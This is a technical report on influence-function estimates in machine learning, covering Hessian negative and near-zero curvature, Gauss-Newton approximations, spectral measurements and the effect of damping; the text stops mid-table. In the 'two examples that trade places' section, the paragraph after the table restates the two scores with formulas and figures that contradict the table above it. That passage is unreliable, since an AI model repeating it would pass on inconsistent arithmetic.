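# Damping, Hessian indefiniteness and regularization choices in influence function estimates

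## Influence functions and the matrix they invert

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted for slightly more or less. The technique comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to find the observations that most affected a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but an influence function needs only one trained model and some derivatives.

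In one example, Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace a classifier's error to four training patients. They trained the classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom were returning patients. The classifier then misclassified many children in the test set. When they computed every training patient's influence on one such error, the four children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. Reading the classifier's coefficients would not have exposed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

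Computing an influence score involves inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The theory requires all of this matrix's eigenvalues to be positive, but the Hessians of trained deep networks don't meet this requirement. Practitioners therefore add a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) or invert a different matrix, and they disagree about what the resulting score means.

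### Curvature along directions

A model's parameters are a list of p numbers, θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z, and training adjusts θ to reduce J(θ), the average loss over the n training examples. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter, and at a minimum all of these slopes are zero.

Entry (j, k) of the p × p Hessian H is the rate at which the slope of the loss in parameter j changes as parameter k moves. Because H is symmetric, it has p perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions v that H only rescales, so that Hv = hv. The eigenvalue h is the curvature of the loss along v. From a point where the gradient is zero, a step of length t along v changes the loss by about ½ht². The loss therefore rises steeply in both directions along v if h is large and positive, stays nearly flat if h is near zero, and falls in both directions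 if h is negative. If every eigenvalue is positive, H is positive definite and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, H is indefinite and the point is a saddle.

### Deriving the score

Give example z a small extra weight ε and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the reweighted loss:

θ(ε) = argmin of J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original minimizer, θ*. Since z has weight 1/n in the average, setting ε = −1/n removes it.

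At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The left side stays at zero as ε varies, and its derivative with respect to ε is therefore zero too. Differentiating and then setting ε = 0 leaves

H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

That is the velocity at which the parameters move as z gains weight. What one usually wants to know about is some output of the model, such as its loss on a test image or the log-probability of a sentence. Write this query output as f(θ). By the chain rule its rate of change is

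I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the influence score. A positive score means that more weight on z raises the query output, so when the output is a test loss, a positive score marks a harmful example (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The estimated effect of deleting z is −I/n. This report keeps the minus sign in the score, but some papers, including *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026), define the score by removal and drop it.

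Written along the eigenvectors, the score is a sum with one term per direction:

I(z, f) = −Σⱼ (vⱼᵀ∇f)(vⱼᵀ∇L) / hⱼ

Each term multiplies the two gradients' components along a direction and divides by the curvature there. For equal gradient components, a direction with curvature 0.01 counts ten thousand times as much as one with curvature 100. Koh and Liang explain this weighting as resistance from the other training examples. Moving along a flat direction barely raises their loss, so an example that pushes that way moves the parameters far. Dividing by the curvature also means that a small error in a small eigenvalue causes a large error in the score.

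### A one-parameter example

As an example, suppose a model predicts θx for input x, with loss ½(θx − y)², and has three training examples (x, y): (1, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The average loss is lowest at θ* = 2. Its second derivative is the mean of x², so H = 2. The gradient of an example's loss is x(θx − y). The query is the model's prediction at x = 5, which is 10 at θ* and has gradient 5.

| Example | Gradient at θ* | Influence score | Predicted change if deleted | Actual change if deleted |
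|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | −2 | 5 | −1.67 | −2 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | −5 | +1.67 | +5 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, and the last one is much too small. This is because deleting an example also removes its contribution to the curvature, while the formula holds H fixed. The example (2, 3) supplies two thirds of the curvature. With a thousand copies of each example in the training set, the formula matches the change in the prediction from deleting one copy to within a tenth of a percent. This error is harmless in large datasets and is unrelated to the sign of the eigenvalues.

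### Where positive definiteness enters

The derivation began by setting the gradient to zero, which assumes that training has reached a stationary point. If training stopped early, an extra term remains. Koh and Liang show that this term has a limited effect. Ignoring higher-order terms, a Newton step (a jump to the stationary point of the local quadratic approximation) is the sum of a part that is the same for every training example and a part equal to ε times the usual influence on the parameters.

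Inverting H requires that none of its eigenvalues be zero. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, make this requirement explicit by deriving the score from the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a single smooth path θ(ε) near ε = 0 when H is invertible. They ensure that H is invertible by assuming that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

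Suppose instead that θ in the example is replaced by a sum of two parameters, α + β. Every pair with α + β = 2 then fits equally well, so the minimizers form a line, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. A query that depends on α alone has no determinate answer. Bae and colleagues observe that networks with more parameters than examples also have many global optima, and that the one training reaches depends on how the optimization runs. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the optimum nearest its start. Continuing from θ* and retraining from scratch can therefore end at different parameters, although both minimize the same reweighted loss.

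A negative eigenvalue is easier to miss, since H may still be invertible and the formula then returns a number without warning. Suppose J(θ) = −θ², which is stationary at θ = 0 with h = −2, and give weight ε to an example whose gradient there is −2, so that its loss falls as θ rises. The formula yields −(1/−2)(−2) = −1, so θ moves down, whereas gradient descent on the reweighted loss would move θ up. The formula correctly describes how the stationary point moves, but that point is a maximum, which training does not follow. In a large model, each negative eigenvalue adds a term of this kind to the sum, and an eigenvalue just below zero adds a very large one.

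Positive definiteness excludes both failures, but it guarantees only that θ(ε) is a local minimum that moves smoothly as ε changes. To conclude that training from scratch would reach the same minimum, we also need the loss to have only one. Koh and Liang ensure this in their derivation by assuming strict convexity, though they relax that assumption in some of their experiments. Logistic regression with a penalty on parameter size satisfies it.

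### Solving the system without storing the matrix

Even if a large network's Hessian were positive definite, it would be too large to store or invert, because it has p² entries. According to Heo and colleagues, one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in half precision. The Hessian has 8 billion rows of that length, so it would take about 128 exabytes. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose gradients they put at 162 MB, the Hessian would still take about 13 petabytes. Inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations.

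The score, however, uses H⁻¹ only in a product with a vector, so one can find s = H⁻¹∇f by solving the linear system Hs = ∇f. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is the computationally demanding step, but each query requires it only once. Scoring each training example then takes one gradient and one dot product, −sᵀ∇L(z, θ*). Solving the system requires only products of the form Hv, where Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. For a single example, computing Hv takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

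Conjugate gradient solves Hs = ∇f by minimizing ½sᵀHs − ∇fᵀs, which has its minimum at the same s. In the one-parameter example, this quadratic is s² − 5s, with its minimum at s = 2.5. Multiplying −2.5 by the first example's gradient of −2 gives the same score of 5 as before. The algorithm chooses its search directions so that each step preserves the progress of the earlier ones. It reaches the exact answer in at most p steps, but users stop far sooner. Each step requires a pass over all n examples. Positive definiteness matters here too, because if H has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic decreases without limit.

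LiSSA, the "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm", avoids the full passes. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it for convex problems, starting from the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

which is valid when H is positive definite and has no eigenvalue above 1. Users rescale the loss to meet the upper limit. Cutting the series off gives a recursion, uⱼ = v + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁, in which a Hessian estimated from one random example or a small batch can stand in for H at each step. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 such steps and averaged ten repetitions for a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, and the scores were accurate.

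The accuracy of the truncated series depends on the eigenvalue h. For h = 0.5, ten terms come within a tenth of a percent of 1/h. For h = 0.001, a thousand terms recover only 63 percent of it. For h = −0.01, a thousand terms sum to about two million, whereas 1/h is −100. The truncated series therefore underestimates the inverse along directions with small positive eigenvalues and diverges along those with negative eigenvalues as terms are added.

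The LiSSA recursion is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradient minimizes, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) used this equivalence to replace trial and error with rules for setting the step size and number of steps. They worked with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues, plus a damping constant λ. The step size should be about one over the sum of the largest eigenvalue and λ, and the number of steps should be proportional to that sum divided by λ. At λ = 5, they recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and at least 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B, whose Gauss-Newton matrix has a largest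 eigenvalue of about 5,600. They also found that too small a batch can prevent convergence even when the step size is right. When the largest eigenvalue is far above λ, halving λ nearly doubles the number of steps, so anyone with a fixed compute budget has a reason to prefer heavy damping whether or not it improves accuracy.

### Two yardsticks

Leave-one-out retraining tests a score against the actual effect of deleting a training example z. One deletes z, trains again, and subtracts the old model's query output from the new model's. The estimate −I/n should match this difference, and agreement is usually summarized by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual differences over many deleted examples. For Koh and Liang's digit classifier, the two matched closely across the 500 training examples with the largest scores. The test requires one training run per deleted example, so the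 benchmark library *dattri* (2024) supplies 5,000 retrained models for each of two small digit-recognition experiments. Neural networks are harder to test because two runs on identical data with different random seeds give different outputs, and deleting one example out of many thousands may change the output less than changing the seed does. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, cite computational and conceptual problems with leave-one-out scores in networks and evaluate by removing groups of examples instead.

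The most common group test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) in *TRAK*. One draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the query output. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' influence scores. The LDS is the Spearman (rank) correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over many queries. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Because each prediction sums over many examples, a good LDS is only indirect evidence that the few top-ranked examples are the right ones. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models suffice, but with repeated seeds the total can reach the thousands. That is too many for routine tuning of a setting such as λ, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) stress in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity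 in Data Attribution*. Seed noise also lowers the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. By their formula for the Pearson version of the score, averaging five runs per subset then yields about 77 percent of the noise-free correlation. For any one query, this factor is the same for every attribution method, so comparisons on a shared set of retrained models remain largely valid, but LDS values from studies with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable.

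## Why trained networks have negative and near-zero curvature

A network's training loss has two sources of curvature. The loss is a nonlinear function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a nonlinear function of the parameters. With the usual loss functions, only the second source can make an eigenvalue of the Hessian negative. Near-zero eigenvalues have several causes, including too little data relative to the number of parameters and very confident predictions.

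### Splitting the Hessian into two parts

Let uᵢ(θ) be the list of outputs that the network computes for training example i, for instance one number per class. The loss on the example depends on θ only through these outputs. Three quantities describe it near the current parameters:

- The Jacobian Dᵢ contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter.
- The output error eᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss ½(u − y)² it is the prediction minus the target. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, it is the predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.
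- The output curvature Cᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

By the chain rule, the example's gradient is Dᵢᵀeᵢ. Both factors depend on θ, so differentiating again gives two terms:

∇²L(zᵢ, θ) = DᵢᵀCᵢDᵢ + Σₐ eᵢₐ ∇²uᵢₐ

Here a runs over the outputs. Averaging over the training set gives

H = G + R

G, the average of the first terms, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. R, the average of the second terms, is the residual curvature, which weights the network's second derivatives by its output errors. If the network were linear in its parameters, ∇²u would be zero and G would be the entire Hessian.

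To find the sign of G's eigenvalues, take any direction v. Moving the parameters along v changes the outputs at the rate Dᵢv, and

vᵀGv = the average of (Dᵢv)ᵀCᵢ(Dᵢv)

When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, Cᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, so no term in this average is negative. Under cross-entropy, for example, each term is the variance of the output changes Dᵢv when a class is drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. G therefore has no negative eigenvalues either, and if vᵀHv is negative for some direction v, vᵀRv must be negative too.

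R is not constrained in this way and can add curvature of either sign, as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter*. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, illustrate why it usually adds both. Apart from the kinks at zero, the output of such a network is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. The only nonzero entries of R therefore couple weights in different layers, so its diagonal is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless R is zero, it must have both negative and positive eigenvalues. The negative curvature carries over into H in directions where G is too small to outweigh it.

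### A network with two parameters

The smallest example is a network whose output is the product w₁w₂, with one training example whose target is 1. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the Jacobian is (w₂, w₁), the output curvature is 1 and the output error is w₁w₂ − 1. The two parts of the Hessian, written row by row, are

G = [w₂², w₁w₂ ; w₁w₂, w₁²]

R = (w₁w₂ − 1) × [0, 1 ; 1, 0]

When the two weights are equal, both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their eigenvalues simply add:

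| w₁ = w₂ | Output error | G + R = H along (1, 1) | G + R = H along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.19 | 1.62 − 0.19 = 1.43 | 0 + 0.19 = 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.42 + 0.21 = 2.63 | 0 − 0.21 = −0.21 |

Along the flat direction (1, −1), one weight grows by t while the other shrinks by t, so their product, the model's output, falls from a² to a² − t². G is zero in this direction because the product doesn't change to first order. The lower output reduces the error if the output was too high, as at 1.1, so the loss curves downward, but increases the error if the output was too low, as at 0.9, so the loss curves upward. The curvature in the steep direction is positive in both cases.

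With many examples, errors of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose two examples have targets 0.8 and 1.2. At w₁w₂ = 1 the errors are 0.2 and −0.2, so R is zero even though the model fits neither example exactly. In a real network the second derivatives differ between examples, so cancellation depends on whether they correlate with the errors.

### Why most eigenvalues are close to zero

Many of the zeros arise because each example adds only a limited number of curved directions to G. Each example contributes DᵢᵀCᵢDᵢ, whose rank (the number of independent directions in which it has any curvature) cannot exceed the rank of Cᵢ. Under cross-entropy with K classes, that limit is K − 1, because adding the same amount to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 10 classes, 10,000 examples supply at most 90,000 curved directions, so a network with a million parameters has at least 910,000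 independent directions in which the curvature of G is exactly zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) shows that for a single-output network with p parameters, N examples leave at least p − N zeros.

In all these directions vᵀHv equals vᵀRv, so whether the loss curves up or down depends only on the term from the remaining output errors. For a score that uses G itself, the exact zeros do less harm than they might appear to. If G is zero along v, then moving along v changes no training example's prediction to first order. Every training gradient therefore has a zero component along v, so the numerator of that term in the influence score is zero as well as the denominator. When an eigenvalue is small but not zero, the numerator may not be zero.

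The rank bound cannot fully explain the near-zero eigenvalues. A language model predicts a token at every position, so with a vocabulary of 8,192 and ten million training tokens, the bound on the rank of G is about 82 billion, far above the parameter count of a small model. Yet Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reports that the mass of near-zero eigenvalues persists when samples far outnumber parameters, and even in the Hessian of the expected loss over the whole data distribution.

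Symmetries among the parameters are another cause. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. In the two-parameter example, the loss is likewise constant along any curve on which w₁w₂ is constant. Let γ(s) be a curve of this kind. The second derivative of the loss along it is zero, which means

γ′ᵀHγ′ + ∇J·γ″ = 0

At a stationary point the gradient ∇J is zero, so the Hessian has exactly zero curvature along γ′. Elsewhere the curvature along γ′ is −∇J·γ″ / |γ′|², which can have either sign. At w₁ = w₂ = 1.1 this formula gives −0.21 again. Every ReLU unit has one such direction, and the curvature along it is negative whenever shrinking the unit's weights slightly would reduce J.

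Arjevani argues that ordinary weight symmetries don't fully explain the observed spectra, since the Hessian of a trained network can have repeated eigenvalues even where the learned weights have no such symmetry. He instead starts from a nearby network, reached by small changes such as removing a bias term, whose Hessian is highly symmetric. This symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and a few others to repeat many times. Returning to the original network breaks the symmetry slightly, so the zeros become a cluster near zero and the repeated eigenvalues spread out. For data in k clusters, one eigenvalue that repeats k − 1 times splits into k − 1 separate large ones. He analyzes three-layer ReLU networks in detail but only sketches the extension to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

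Confident predictions also flatten the loss. In a two-class problem where the network assigns probability p to the correct class, the output curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. When a network fits its training data well under cross-entropy, G is therefore small even in directions that change the network's outputs a lot.

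A near-perfect fit is a common reason for ignoring R, but under cross-entropy it does not by itself make R small relative to G. Hong and colleagues list conditions that make R negligible, including a very wide network, which stays close to linear in its parameters throughout training, and a near-perfect fit, which shrinks the output errors that weight R. Under squared loss, a near-perfect fit does make R negligible, because the output curvature stays at 1 while the errors go to zero. Under cross-entropy, the error is 1 − p and the output curvature is p(1 − p). These are almost equal for confident predictions, so R and G shrink at about the same rate.

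### Why training leaves negative eigenvalues

A negative eigenvalue means that training did not end at a local minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi name early stopping and non-convex objectives as the usual reasons. But negative eigenvalues also remain after very long training. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained small networks and found that the gradient norm was still around 10⁻⁴ at the end, with some small negative eigenvalues remaining.

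The speed of gradient descent explains why the negative eigenvalues left after training tend to be small. Near a point where the loss has negative curvature h along some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from that point along that direction by 1 + η|h|. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the distance grows tenfold in about 24 steps, so training quickly leaves the region. With h = −0.001, the same growth takes about 23,000 steps, and the loss falls too little in that time to justify continuing. Influence scores use the inverse Hessian, however, so they multiply the component along this direction by 1/h = −1,000.

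### Estimating a spectrum too large to compute

Computing every eigenvalue requires the full matrix, which limits exact spectra to networks with thousands of parameters. For larger networks researchers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, an older method from numerical analysis that needs only products of the form Hv. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain it in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. The procedure has four steps:

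1. Draw a random vector of unit length. On average its squared component along each of the p eigenvectors is 1/p, so it samples them evenly.
2. Multiply the vector by H, subtract the parts of the result that lie along earlier vectors, and rescale to unit length. Repeat this m times, each time starting from the newest vector.
3. Express H in terms of the m vectors. The result is an m × m matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and directly beside it, so computing its eigenvalues is cheap.
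4. Let each of these m eigenvalues stand for a group of eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector estimates the group's share of the total.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the method's estimate with the exact spectrum of a network with 15,910 parameters. With 90 steps and ten random starting vectors, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed densities was about 0.0012, where each density has a total area of 1.

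The number of steps limits how close to zero the method can resolve eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps reach one hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and 1,200 steps reach less than a millionth. If H has large eigenvalues of both signs, the method has to find both ends of the spectrum first, which roughly halves the effective number of steps.

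Rounding errors also limit the method. They make the vectors lose orthogonality, so the method finds the same eigenvalue repeatedly, producing "ghost" copies. Reorthogonalizing each new vector against all the earlier ones prevents this, but requires storing them all. For a model with 168 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 GB for 1,200 vectors, spread over 16 GPUs. The amount of data matters less. In the same study, spectra estimated from 10 million and 100 million tokens did not differ significantly. Some studies use far fewer tokens. *WinQ* (2026), which concerns training language models at low numerical precision, estimates spectra from 200,000.

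### Image classifiers, 2016 to 2019

The first measurements computed exact Hessian eigenvalues for small networks. In 2016, Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clusters of points. Two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, and making the network larger only added more eigenvalues at or near zero. Their 2017 study varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50 and found about as many large eigenvalues as classes. On 1,000 handwritten digits, networks with 10 to 70 hidden units had the same large eigenvalues and the same proportion of negative ones. The negative eigenvalues remained even though training had continued well past the point where the loss stopped improving noticeably, but they were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the largest positive ones. Sagun and colleagues concluded that R has little effect and that one could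 ignore it if the output errors were uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives.

Results from larger networks did not support that conclusion. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, estimated the spectra of H, G and R separately for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. The large isolated eigenvalues came from G, and R had none. Most of the mass around zero came from R, and on the training data this part of the spectrum was much narrower for G than for R. R was never negligible compared with G and sometimes exceeded it. On test data the spectrum of R was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, as expected for a matrix whose diagonal is zero. Some of the training Hessians had negative eigenvalues after hundreds of epochs (passes through the data), even though Papyan had chosen the initial learning rate from 100 candidates and lowered it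 twice.

A follow-up, Papyan's *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), traced the large eigenvalues to averages over classes within G. Examples from the same class change the outputs in similar ways, so their contributions to G add up along a few shared directions.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian's eigenvalues through training. In a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 percent of training. After that, more than 99.99 percent of eigenvalues were close to zero. How much negative curvature remained depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the squared negative eigenvalues totaled 0.025 and the squared positive ones 0.179. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the totals were 0.025 and 0.036. The absolute values of the ImageNet eigenvalues had nearly equal totals,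 0.434 for the negative ones and 0.449 for the positive ones.

Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the small negative eigenvalues in earlier studies were an artifact of tiny datasets, which a network can fit perfectly. On ImageNet, even a much larger model would not reach zero loss. This agrees with the form of R, which does not vanish if output errors remain at the end of training.

The size of the eigenvalues can also be partly arbitrary. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Multiplying that layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to those weights by 10 and the curvature by 100. Whether an eigenvalue of 0.01 counts as small therefore depends on the scale of the weights, and so does the effect of adding a fixed constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

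Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) examined how reliable negative eigenvalues are in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier with 3.3 million parameters, on handwritten digits and computed the most extreme eigenvalues of each sign. The direction of greatest positive curvature kept a similar curvature over thousands of training steps, but the most negative direction at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps. They then moved the parameters along each eigenvector and compared the actual loss with the quadratic predicted from the eigenvalue. The two agreed acceptably along the most positive direction, even for large steps, but soon diverged along the most negative one. The step that lowered the loss most was close to 1/h times the gradient component when the eigenvalue h was positive, but had no clear relation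 to h when it was negative.

These results suggest, at least for one small network, that the factor 1/h in an influence score is informative where the curvature is positive and nearly meaningless where it is negative. Alain and colleagues computed only the extreme eigenvalues, so their results don't show whether the factor is informative along the far more numerous directions with curvature near zero.

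### Language models, 2025 and 2026

For very large language models, only coarse spectra exist. *HessFormer* (2025) describes a spectrum for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but the computation was limited to ten Lanczos steps because ghost eigenvalues appeared beyond that. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used the same number of steps on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. By the rule of thumb above, ten steps show only the two ends of the spectrum. They also computed the loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. A model need not be at a minimum of the loss on text outside its training set, so these negative eigenvalues are weak evidence about the Hessian that an influence score requires. Granziol and Juarev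 call the plot only indicative.

Their test of cross-layer curvature is more informative. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they multiplied the Hessian by random vectors, then did so again without the interactions between layers. The result for each layer was off by 94 percent on average, and its cosine similarity with the full product was only 0.31. The test does not separate G from R, but in a ReLU network all of R lies in these interactions. Approximations that treat each layer separately, such as K-FAC and EK-FAC, omit the interactions.

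Meterez and colleagues provide the most detailed spectra of a language model so far. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters (168 million including its embedding layers) on 3 billion tokens of web text at three batch sizes. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on both H and G at three points in training. H had negative eigenvalues, and its spectrum changed little between the middle and the end of training. The largest eigenvalues of H and G agreed at every batch size, and the smaller ones agreed best at the largest batch size, 1,024 sequences.

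They also measured the Hessian after dividing by the scaling factors of Adam, the optimizer that trained the model. The negative eigenvalues were then as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first layer of each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly inactive units in those layers, whose gradients are so small that Adam's scaling factors approach zero. Dividing by such a small factor enlarges any curvature that exists. Influence scores use the inverse of the unscaled Hessian, so these magnitudes do not apply to them.

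Negative eigenvalues also complicate other calculations. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the square root of the Hessian, which is not real when an eigenvalue is negative. The paper therefore raises every eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

Late in training, G describes the path of the loss well without the negative curvature in H. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic that uses G in place of H and continued training on it. When they did this 90 percent of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the decrease in the true loss to within 10 percent for at least another 8.4 percent of the token budget, at every batch size. When they did it halfway through, the prediction stayed that accurate for at most 1.9 percent of the budget. This does not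 establish that G gives the right influence scores, because the training loss depends mostly on directions with large gradients, while the inverse used to compute influence gives the most weight to flat directions.

Over the measured range, the spectra also show no clear boundary between curved and flat directions, so there is no evident cutoff below which one could treat the curvature as zero. At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectra had a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. Below this group, the eigenvalues declined smoothly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. At those rates, the eigenvalue of rank 10 million is about 80 times smaller than that of rank 100,000 in G, and about 20 times smaller in H. Most of the model's 168 million directions rank lower still.

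## How damping changes an influence score

Damping changes every term of an influence score by an amount that depends on the curvature along that term's direction. It cannot affect only the flat directions, because the curvature eigenvalues of a trained network approach zero gradually, with no gap between the flat directions and the rest.

### The score, direction by direction

Damping adds λ to each diagonal entry of the curvature matrix. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by λ. Let aⱼ be the query gradient's component along eigenvector vⱼ, and let bⱼ be the component of −∇L, the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. The score's minus sign is then part of bⱼ, and

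I(z, f) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / (hⱼ + λ)

Damping doesn't change the trained model or either gradient, so it only reweights the products aⱼbⱼ. When the eigenvalue h is much larger than λ, the weight 1/(h + λ) is close to the undamped weight 1/h. When h equals λ, the weight is half the undamped one, and when h is much smaller than λ, it is close to 1/λ. As long as no eigenvalue is negative, no direction's weight can exceed 1/λ.

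When λ is near zero, this ceiling is so high that the flattest directions dominate the sum, provided both gradients have some component along them. When λ is far above the largest eigenvalue, all the weights are nearly equal, so the score ranks training examples by Σ aⱼbⱼ, the plain dot product of the two gradients. Some researchers use this dot product by itself as an attribution method and call it "Hessian-free". *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some public comparisons the dot product beat influence scores computed with LiSSA.

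Most values of λ in use lie between the two limits. The largest eigenvalue of Mistral 7B's Gauss-Newton matrix is about 5,600, so at λ = 5 a completely flat direction still gets about 1,100 times as much weight as the steepest one.

A fixed λ also shrinks influence scores more as a classifier grows more confident, so the same value damps lightly early in training and heavily later. Suppose all the curvature along some direction comes from examples that the model classifies correctly with probability p, and the output changes at unit rate along that direction. The gradient component is 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), so without damping their ratio stays close to 1. Adding λ = 0.001 to the curvature makes the ratio 1.10 at p = 0.9, 0.50 at p = 0.999 and 0.09 at p = 0.9999.

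### Two examples that trade places

Take a model with two directions, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. The query has components (1, 0.1). Training example A has components (1, 0), so it pushes only along the steep direction, and B has components (0.2, 0.5). Their scores are

A: 1/(1 + λ)

B: 0.2/(1 + λ) + 0.05/(0.01 + λ)

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Share of B's score from the flat direction |
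|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 0.056 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 33% |

Suppose training example A has an influence score of 0.8/(1 + λ) and example B has a score of 0.05/(0.01 + λ), where λ is the damping added to the curvature. B's score is about 5.7 times A's at λ = 0.001, but A's is higher at λ = 0.1. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.056. A's score changes little over this range because the curvature in its only direction is 1, which is far larger than λ.

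Both orders are computed correctly. If 0.01 is the true curvature of the flat direction, then a small increase in B's weight moves the query output further than the same increase in A's. But the undamped score is only as reliable as that eigenvalue. An error of up to 0.005 in either direction could put B's undamped score anywhere from 3.5 to 10.2, while at λ = 0.1 the score would stay between 0.62 and 0.66. Damping makes the score less sensitive to errors in small eigenvalues, but it also biases the score against examples that act through flat directions.

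As λ changes, a pair of examples can switch order at most once if there are two directions, but can switch back if there are more. If no eigenvalue is negative, the pair switches at most as many times as the difference between the two examples' products aⱼbⱼ changes sign from the flattest direction to the steepest. In a network with millions of directions this limit is very loose, so finding the same order at two values of λ doesn't guarantee it for the values in between.

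### Damping a negative eigenvalue

Now add a third direction with eigenvalue −0.02, along which the product of the gradient components is 0.01. Its contribution to the score is 0.01/(λ − 0.02):

| λ | Contribution |
|---|---|
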